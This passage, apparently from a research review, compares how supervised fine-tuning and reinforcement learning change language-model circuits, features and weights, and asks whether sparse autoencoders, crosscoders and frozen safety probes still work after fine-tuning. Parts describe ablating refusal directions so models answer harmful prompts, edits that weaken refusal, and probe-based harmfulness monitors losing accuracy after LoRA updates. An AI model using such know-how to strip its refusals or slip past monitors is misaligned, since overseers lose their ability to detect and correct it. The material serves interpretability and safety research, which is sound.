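| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Original heads kept | | 52% | 68% |
| Expected by chance | | 46% | 51% |

The last row, calculated from the circuit sizes, is high because each circuit contains about half of the model's heads. Supervised fine-tuning kept only 6 percentage points more of the original circuit than a random set of heads would, while reinforcement learning kept 17 points more. The methods differed mainly at high accuracy on the new task, and at low accuracy they preserved similar shares of the circuit.

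Three features of the study limit what it shows about forgetting. The reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so it may have raised the overlap by restoring original heads that supervised fine-tuning had displaced from the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also traced the circuit for science questions, the task that training was meant to change, and not the circuits for the older abilities that supervised fine-tuning damaged. They report no repeated searches on the same model, so some of the difference could be search noise.

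The model trained with reinforcement learning also had the larger KL divergence from the original. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured this divergence on prompts that test older abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference optimisation, changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but froze the weights it had left unchanged, they got almost the same model.

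Reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, but it could have affected a larger share of its mechanisms. The changed weights were spread over nearly every weight matrix, and a few changed weights in every attention head could affect every circuit. The updates also had almost full rank, so, unlike a LoRA adapter, they could alter a matrix's effect in almost every independent direction.

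The percentage also depends on the rule for deciding whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a rule adapted to the precision of the stored numbers and found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, still far fewer than supervised fine-tuning had changed.

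Part of the remaining difference comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0002. If each training step moved the weight by 0.000003, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the stored value would change only after about 65 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main influence on how many weights change. Developers use lower rates for reinforcement learning because higher ones make it unstable.

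The number of weights that change also depends on where the training answers come from. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference optimisation on unfamiliar data left less than 8% unchanged. With these data, supervised fine-tuning changed fewer weights than preference optimisation, the reverse of the usual pattern.

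### Features and repeated training runs

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a better-matched comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method separately, starting from the same weights and using the same dataset of mathematics problems. They then trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one shared list of features. Each feature $k$ has a separate output vector $W_k$ for the original and the tuned model, and the score

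$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|W_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|W_k^{\text{original}}\|_1 + \|W_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for one found only in the tuned model.

Most features scored about 0.5 after either method. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features above 0.8 and some near 0, meaning they had almost disappeared from the tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. It also changed the models' abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

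The models were trained on the same problems but learned from different text. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to reproduce a teacher's full reasoning, and in reinforcement learning, they learned from their own attempts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of where the text came from.

A single run of each method also doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that tend to be active on the same text. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model and measured the distance between two models as one minus the Jaccard index of their sets of pairs.

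| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the model by clearly more than the variation between repeated runs. Reinforcement learning did not, although it improved the model's accuracy on its task. Reinforcement learning could still have made the same small change in every run, hidden by the variation between runs.

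The gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO may also reflect step size, because the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times as high. More steps alone made little difference for DPO, whose distance from the original stayed about the same from 12 to 60 steps. The pairs show only which features are active together. Chen and colleagues also ablated features to test for new causal roles, but the results were mixed, so they don't claim that the mechanism changed.

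### Refusal trained in three ways

The comparisons so far concern methods that teach a model to solve problems. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. They applied each method to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

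They traced the refusal computation with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, in three steps:

1. Patch whole layers to find the five with the largest effect on refusal.
2. Estimate the effect of each component in those layers with a fast gradient-based approximation.
3. Patch the MLPs and the five highest-ranked heads individually to measure their effects exactly.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
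|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 has the largest effect and suppresses refusal (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Effects spread evenly over components | Uneven effects, mainly from MLPs | Effects spread evenly over components |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers promote refusal | The MLP in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | MLPs in the top layers promote refusal |

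In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. The architecture also mattered. MLPs dominated in Qwen3-8B whatever the training method, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the balance between attention heads and MLPs depended on the method.

Some of the details are uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma-2-9B was stable after reasoning-augmented training (a correlation of 0.93) but not after ordinary fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). The unstable rankings may arise because many components have similar effects, so small errors would change their order. The study also used the same random seed throughout, so it doesn't show how much the circuits would vary between training runs.

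After ORPO, Gemma-2-9B complied with 3.4% of a set of adversarial harmful prompts, compared with 44.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, so some differences between the circuits may reflect how thoroughly the model learned to refuse. ORPO also used fewer prompts (11,179, compared with about 20,000 for the other methods) because it needs pairs of responses.

Other properties of refusal seem more stable. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction for refusing unsafe requests with the one for declining questions the model can't answer. Further training on both kinds of refusal reduced the cosine similarity between the two directions by at most 0.05 in the three models tested. The two directions could still have moved together.

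### A steering edit that survives without its effect

The natural way to check whether a mechanism survived is to look for it where it was before. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show how this can mislead. They built steering into the weights of five models, then trained the models further. Their main edit that adds a behaviour makes answers shorter. They estimated a direction $d$ for brevity by contrasting prompts that elicit short and long answers, then changed each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

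$$W' = W + a\,(d d^\top W)$$

This amplifies the matrix's existing output along $d$ by an amount that depends on $a$. They measured the average length of answers to 300 prompts for brief summaries.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 tokens | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
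| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The edit kept its effect in every model after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect lasted in the three Llama models, mostly disappeared in Qwen3-14B and disappeared completely in SOLAR-10.7B. But supervised fine-tuning left the edit itself almost unchanged in every model, restoring at most 0.1% of the original strength along the brevity direction.

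Averaged over all the experiments, training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the edited directions as along random ones. But these changes were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have undone the edits. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models developed other ways to produce the old behaviour, though they didn't trace what those were. Another possibility for SOLAR-10.7B is that supervised fine-tuning lengthens its answers even without the edit, and the edit still makes them shorter than they would otherwise be. The team reports answer lengths for its unedited control models after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning.

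A second edit, which weakened refusal, also lost much of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but little after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the methods themselves, because the two kinds of training used different datasets and settings. About 0.1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained refusals, which directly trained the behaviour that the edit had weakened. Reinforcement learning provided a much sparser signal against the edit.

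### A token that changes its role

Fine-tuning can also leave a circuit mostly in place but change how it responds to a particular input. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) studied how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model trained on cybersecurity text, classifies malicious scripts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the comparison. Each malicious script was paired with a harmless one containing the same suspicious command, so the command alone didn't reveal whether a script was malicious.

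Patching identified a similar route in both models, from one head in the first layer to several heads in layer 12, although the most important of these layer 12 heads differed. Foundation-Sec was more accurate, with 100% on 74 matched pairs compared with 95.3% for Llama. The fine-tuned model would seem to use an improved version of the same mechanism, judging by its accuracy and the location of its circuit.

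Fetterman then replaced the embedding of each suspicious command with an average embedding, which removes its meaning. For one family of commands, this lowered Llama's score for "malicious" by 1.60 on average but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. The commands had therefore been raising Llama's score and lowering Foundation-Sec's. Foundation-Sec still classified the ordinary versions of these scripts correctly, apparently by using the surrounding content.

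The reversal mattered when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they do. Foundation-Sec missed some of the rewritten scripts, including scripts from this family, while Llama missed none. Standard test data would not have revealed this weakness because it came from the same distribution as the training data.

This is good evidence that the two models treat the command differently, but weaker evidence about which training caused the difference. Foundation-Sec was trained from the base version of Llama 3.1, while the comparison model is the instruction-tuned version, so the two differ in instruction tuning as well as security training. The reversal also rests on a small sample, since only 19 of the 293 pairs belonged to this command family.

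### What a matched comparison would need

The evidence is fairly consistent that supervised fine-tuning changes models more than reinforcement learning does when developers use each in the usual way. It is much less clear whether the method itself causes the difference, because the two methods usually come with different data, learning rates and amounts of training.

Data is probably the most serious confound, since changing the source of the answers was enough to make supervised fine-tuning change few weights. An experiment could separate source from method by training copies of one model on the same prompts in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and reinforcement learning. If the two models that learned from their own answers kept similar circuits and the one that learned from the teacher did not, the source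 would be the likely cause. None of the circuit studies above includes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

Researchers could compare training methods by matching the models on how far their weights moved, on KL divergence or on accuracy on the new task. Matching the number of steps would not equalize the amount of training, because a step can be ten times as large in one method as in another. A developer choosing a method can match accuracy to see which one preserves more of the model's mechanisms. A researcher testing whether reinforcement learning itself protects circuits should match the distance moved, because otherwise it may preserve them only by taking smaller steps. Training each model at several learning rates and saving checkpoints would allow both comparisons.

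Researchers should also compare circuits for abilities that the training did not target, and test whether the original circuits still work in the trained models.

Each method also needs several training runs. With four runs for each of two methods, there are 70 ways to divide the eight results into two groups of four. If the methods did not differ, the chance that all four results for one would lie above or below all four for the other is 2 in 70, or about 3%. It is harder to show that a single method changes a model more than repeated runs differ from each other. Chen and colleagues treat the original model as one more run. With $k$ runs, the probability that the original is the odd one out by chance can be as high as $1/(k+1)$, so reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 runs, however large the difference is.

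## Do features keep their meaning after fine-tuning?

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by reading the text on which it fires most strongly. If a feature of a base model fires on descriptions of violence, they may call it a violence feature and later use it to monitor or steer a chat model fine-tuned from that base. The label can become wrong even if the feature's direction hasn't changed, because the chat model may activate that direction on different text or use it for something else.

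There are two main ways to compare features across models. One is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The other is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for both models, as Shi and colleagues did to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Like an SAE's training, a crosscoder's balances reconstruction error against a penalty on active features, but it does so for both models at once. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give an objective that, for two models A and B, amounts to

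$$\|x^A - \hat x^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat x^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations on the same text, $\hat x^A$ and $\hat x^B$ are their reconstructions, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions it writes in the two models. Each feature therefore has only one firing strength for both models.

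With both methods, a fault in the dictionary can look like a change in the model. The base SAE may fit badly because the model's coordinates have shifted or because the text is unfamiliar, even if the model has learned no new concepts. A crosscoder's penalty term may make a feature look new when the base model already has it.

### Applying the old dictionary

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models. They then replaced the layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions suffered. Their main score is

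$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on next-token prediction with the layer set to zero, reconstructed or left alone. The table gives the results for the chat models.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 99.01% | 69.2% |
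| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 25.32% | −1499% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat | 99.40% | 79.1% |

The base model's SAE worked almost as well as the chat model's own SAE on Mistral-7B, but it failed on Gemma v1 2B, where its reconstructions were far worse than predicting the average activation.

The loss score is easy to do well on because its baseline sets a whole layer to zero, which ruins the model and makes almost anything look good by comparison. On answers the Mistral chat model had written, the base SAE tripled the loss, from 0.16 to 0.49, and still scored 97.42%. The chat model's own SAE did little better, with a loss of 0.46. Both SAEs were trained on general text, so the unfamiliar text probably raised the loss more than the change of model did.

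The table also excludes the fewer than 1% of activations with extremely large norms, which occur mostly at start-of-text markers and line breaks. With these included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance in the Mistral chat model. Training the SAE further on 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% explained by an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure on Gemma v1 2B to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights. This explains why the old dictionary stopped fitting, but we can't infer from it whether the chat model's concepts changed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) showed that an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) can carry SAE weights even between models of different sizes. If such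 a map restored the fit on Gemma v1 2B, the chat model would have kept similar features in different coordinates, much as a frozen probe can fail because the direction it reads has rotated.

Compression seems to do less harm. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on the original models still worked on the pruned models, though slightly less well than SAEs trained on the pruned models.

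A frozen SAE can also fit worse when nobody has touched the model. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, kept the weights fixed and changed the inputs, which changed the directions that carry most of the activations' size. They measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F$$

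where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the main directions of the new activations and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ onto those of the dictionary. Their remedy rotates and refits the directions that features write, while every feature keeps firing on the same inputs with the same strength. It matched or beat retraining on the new data in tests of causal faithfulness. A poor fit after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of new concepts unless the researcher has kept the text the same.

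### Old features on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separately measured how changing the text and changing the model affect SAE reconstruction. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six models (two sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5) at three depths. Switching the base model's input from general text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the text. The Qwen models lost very little, which the team attributes to conversations in Qwen's base training data.

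Why does the old dictionary still fit? Kissane and colleagues had suggested that base and chat activations are simply very similar. Galichin and colleagues therefore ran both versions of each model on identical text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens they measured

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}$$

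where MSE is the mean squared error. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The Jaccard overlap between the features that fired in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. The team calls this feature drift: the chat model uses the same dictionary but activates different entries in it.

The overlap is low partly because it was measured on the tokens where the models differed most. A useful control would be the overlap between two activations of the base model that are as far apart as the base and fine-tuned models' activations on those tokens. Each SAE also keeps only the 100 highest-scoring features on each token, so small changes in the scores can change which features near the cutoff are kept.

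The causal test on refusal is stronger evidence. The team estimated the refusal direction of the Gemma-2-2B chat model. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more each fired on harmful prompts, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. For each list, they combined the features' directions with non-negative weights to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

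| Features chosen from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before ablation, all responses to harmful prompts were safe. The chat model's refusals therefore depend on directions that the base SAE had already learned, but that the base model doesn't activate in the same way on harmful requests. A cosine of 0.51 is well above the roughly 0.17 that the best combination of 64 random directions would typically reach in this model's 2,304 dimensions. It still leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new.

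The two lists also came from different prompt formats. The chat model received its usual conversation template, while the base model got only the instruction and a line break. Some of the features may have fired because of the template, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Repurposed features are harder to find without a target behaviour. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) also applied a base SAE to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but searched for any features specific to the chat model. The features it found were not interpretable. The post suggests possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and an SAE that was too small or not trained enough.

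### Similar activations, different features

Two activations can point in almost the same direction and yet produce different SAE features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 1B IT on four tasks. Chopra compared activations from before and after this training, then passed both through an SAE trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarity at the end of training for the activations and then for the feature strengths.

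| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 → 0.874 | 0.992 → 0.830 | 0.960 → 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 → 0.894 | 0.993 → 0.909 | 0.968 → 0.708 |
| Refusal (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 → 0.898 | 0.996 → 0.883 | 0.980 → 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 → 0.949 | 0.995 → 0.957 | 0.976 → 0.873 |

Chopra argues that any change in the features must reflect a shift in representation, because the SAE was frozen. This is true in the narrow sense that identical activations would produce identical features. But these SAEs set a feature to zero whenever its score is below a threshold, so a small shift in representation can produce a much larger change in the features.

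Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first is always 10, and the SAE subtracts it as a constant. Feature A activates when the second coordinate exceeds 2, and feature B activates when the third does.

| | Activation | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (10, 2.1, 1.9) | 2.1 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | (10, 1.9, 2.1) | 0 | 2.1 |

The activation has rotated by about 1.6 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the original is 0.9996. The feature activations before and after have a cosine similarity of 0, because one feature has switched off and the other has switched on. Later layers that use the activation directly would receive almost the same input as before.

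High similarity between activations can be just as misleading, because it can hide a real change. If the activation had changed from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), the cosine would still be 0.96, the lowest value in Chopra's table, even though everything except the constant had changed and the switch from A to B was real. We can't tell from the two cosines alone which case we have.

Subtracting the constant first would help, since the cosine of the remaining parts is 0.995 in the first example and 0 in the second. Researchers could also add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the similarity of the features falls. Chopra nudged activations along the main directions of change and counted the features that switched on or off, but compared those directions only with one another, not with random ones.

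At layer 22, tool training rotated the activations slightly more than refusal training did, but changed the features much less. This suggests that how much features change depends on the direction of the activation shift as well as its size, although each task had its own test text, which could also explain the difference.

Chopra's conclusions about which features changed are less secure. For example, Chopra concludes that refusal training disrupts early layers most, because it flipped 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the procedure collects ten flipped features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 when measured by the similarities in the table.

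Fine-tuning also reportedly disrupts features unrelated to the task, but the measured share of such features depends on the size of the SAE. After tool training, the share at layer 22 was 42.5% with an SAE of about 16,000 features, 26% with 65,000 and 12% with 262,000. The fine-tuned model was the same each time, so the SAE alone accounted for the variation.

### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

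Researchers can look for new features more directly with a crosscoder, by comparing the lengths of each feature's output vectors for the base and chat models. If the base model's vector has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the chat model.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features appeared exclusive to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposing directions. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these concepts in a new way.

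Many features that appear exclusive to one model are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the penalty creates them.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's base-model vector to zero even though the concept is weakly present in the base model. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For a concept of size $b$ in one model, the crosscoder's vector has the length $d$ that minimises $(b - d)^2 + 0.4d$, which is $b - 0.2$, or zero if $b$ is smaller than 0.2. A concept of size 1 in the chat model therefore gets a vector of length 0.8. If its size in the base model is 0.15, its base-model vector has length zero, and the concept looks new in the chat model.

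In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together. The penalty doesn't discourage this split because it adds up the lengths of the vectors in the two models, so the pair gets the same penalty as one shared feature.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature $j$ and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

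$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, while a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. In a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only failed this kind of test.

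To correct this, the team used BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of text. Vectors no longer shrink, and splitting a concept into two features uses up an extra place within the limit. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test, and many were interpretable, such as one that fires when a user states something false.

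They also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers and comparing the predictions with the real chat model's. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the features with the strongest chat-only scores closed 50% of the gap in predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the same scores did not identify the important features. Shi and colleagues' counts of new features also rely on vector lengths, so those counts are only as reliable as the crosscoder used to produce them.

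### Changes that a crosscoder misses

Even the corrected crosscoder fails to capture much of what fine-tuning does. Over full answers, all its features together closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that an SAE trained only on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap.

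In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparison of two Claude models, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The reason is probably competition for space in the dictionary. As they point out, a shared feature reduces the error in both models, whereas an exclusive one reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive feature has to cover more cases to be included. Setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with a lower penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

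The bias matters most when fine-tuning has a narrow effect. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that had learned one specific thing, such as a false fact or a hidden preference. They added a term to the objective,

$$\|(x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z\|^2$$

where $z$ lists the feature strengths and each $W$ contains one model's output vectors. This rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models, however small. It found features that controlled the trained behaviours, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects.

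*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model in advance. This makes features exclusive to one model easier to find, but reserving a feature for one model isn't evidence that the other lacks it. Checking that requires a separate test, such as the ratio above.

### Repurposed and suppressed features

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) examines why supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning improves a model's reasoning but damages its general performance. Its crosscoder analysis found that fine-tuning repurposed shared features for reasoning and suppressed features that belonged to the base model.

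To separate their effects, the paper blocked the training updates to one group of features at a time. Blocking updates to the shared features prevented the models from learning to reason, but blocking updates to the base-only features did not, so the models could learn to reason without those features being suppressed.

This intervention is better evidence than the crosscoder's labels alone, because it changes what training can do. But it still uses those labels to form the groups, and shrinkage could make a weakened shared feature look base-only. The paper also reports that steering base models with the features it linked to reasoning improved performance by 3.46%. This small gain is consistent with base models already having some of the relevant features, but it doesn't show that those features account for most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

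### When is it still the same feature?

A base SAE and a crosscoder can describe the same change differently. Suppose a feature that used to fire on insults now also fires on requests for dangerous instructions. The base SAE shows the old feature firing on new inputs. A crosscoder has only one firing strength for each feature across both models, so it can't represent a feature as active in the chat model and silent in the base model on the same text. It may instead assign the new cases to a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues list as a major limitation that their method can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that fire on new inputs.

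Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced a version of this problem with artificial data. When the same underlying feature tended to fire at different times in two models, the crosscoder represented it as two separate features, one exclusive to each model. A researcher could therefore count one repurposed feature as one lost and one gained.

Average activation is also too coarse to show whether a feature has kept its meaning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a fixed SAE to successive checkpoints and defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation. If a feature fires on 10% of examples with strength 2, its mean is 0.2. The mean doubles if the feature fires on 20% of examples with the same strength, or on the same 10% with strength 4. The paper also tracks how often each feature fires, which separates these cases, but a feature could keep the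 same mean and frequency while firing on entirely different text.

A feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that directions continue to drift after features have acquired a recognisable meaning, and settle only late in training.

A feature's effect on later layers is separate from what activates it. Kassem and colleagues test this effect by steering the base model with a direction found in the fine-tuned model. If the same behaviour appears, the base model's later layers could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may mainly have changed when it becomes active. The earlier account of the feature's effects would then still hold, but the description of the text that activates it would need revising.

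Sometimes different circuits in the same model use different directions for the same feature. In an example from an online discussion of SAEs, a base model has a direction for "elephant", and an old circuit reads it to recall facts about elephants. Fine-tuning shifts the direction slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features. A new circuit reads the shifted direction, while the old one still reads the original.

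If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, an elephant activation along the new one reaches the old circuit at 95% of its strength. An SAE might reasonably have a single elephant feature for both, and a monitor that only needs to detect elephants could use either direction. Ablating the original direction would remove about 90% of the new circuit's input, so this ablation would barely distinguish the two directions.

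The old and new circuits respond differently if a researcher pushes the model's activations only along the part of the new direction that is at right angles to the original. The old circuit doesn't respond to this push, but the new circuit receives about 31% of it. If the push changes what the model has newly learned about elephants but not the facts it knew before, using the label "elephant" for both directions hides a difference that matters for editing the model.

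## Do probes trained on one model still work on its successors?

Like a sparse autoencoder, a frozen probe applies directions learned on one model to another model. A probe is easier to check, because its test prompts have labels. Even so, two benchmarks from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Duan found that training a small adapter often made frozen probes much less accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes stayed accurate after distillation, which involves far more training.

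Both measured AUC, here the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one.

### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan trained probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** detecting harmful requests.
- **Privacy:** detecting text that contains personal information.
- **Refusal-compliance:** separating unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The prompts came from XSTest, a public test set.
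- **High-stakes:** separating high-stakes from low-stakes situations in artificial prompts on matched topics.

Each probe read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes per layer, each on a different 85% of the training data.

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, so there were 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe, which Duan calls cells. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

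| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The cells are far from independent, because merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes. The merged and unmerged versions had almost the same big drops (Jaccard overlap of 0.98), so the fine-tuning results come from only eight adapters, four for each model. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times, the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024, so a single odd training run is unlikely to explain the losses.

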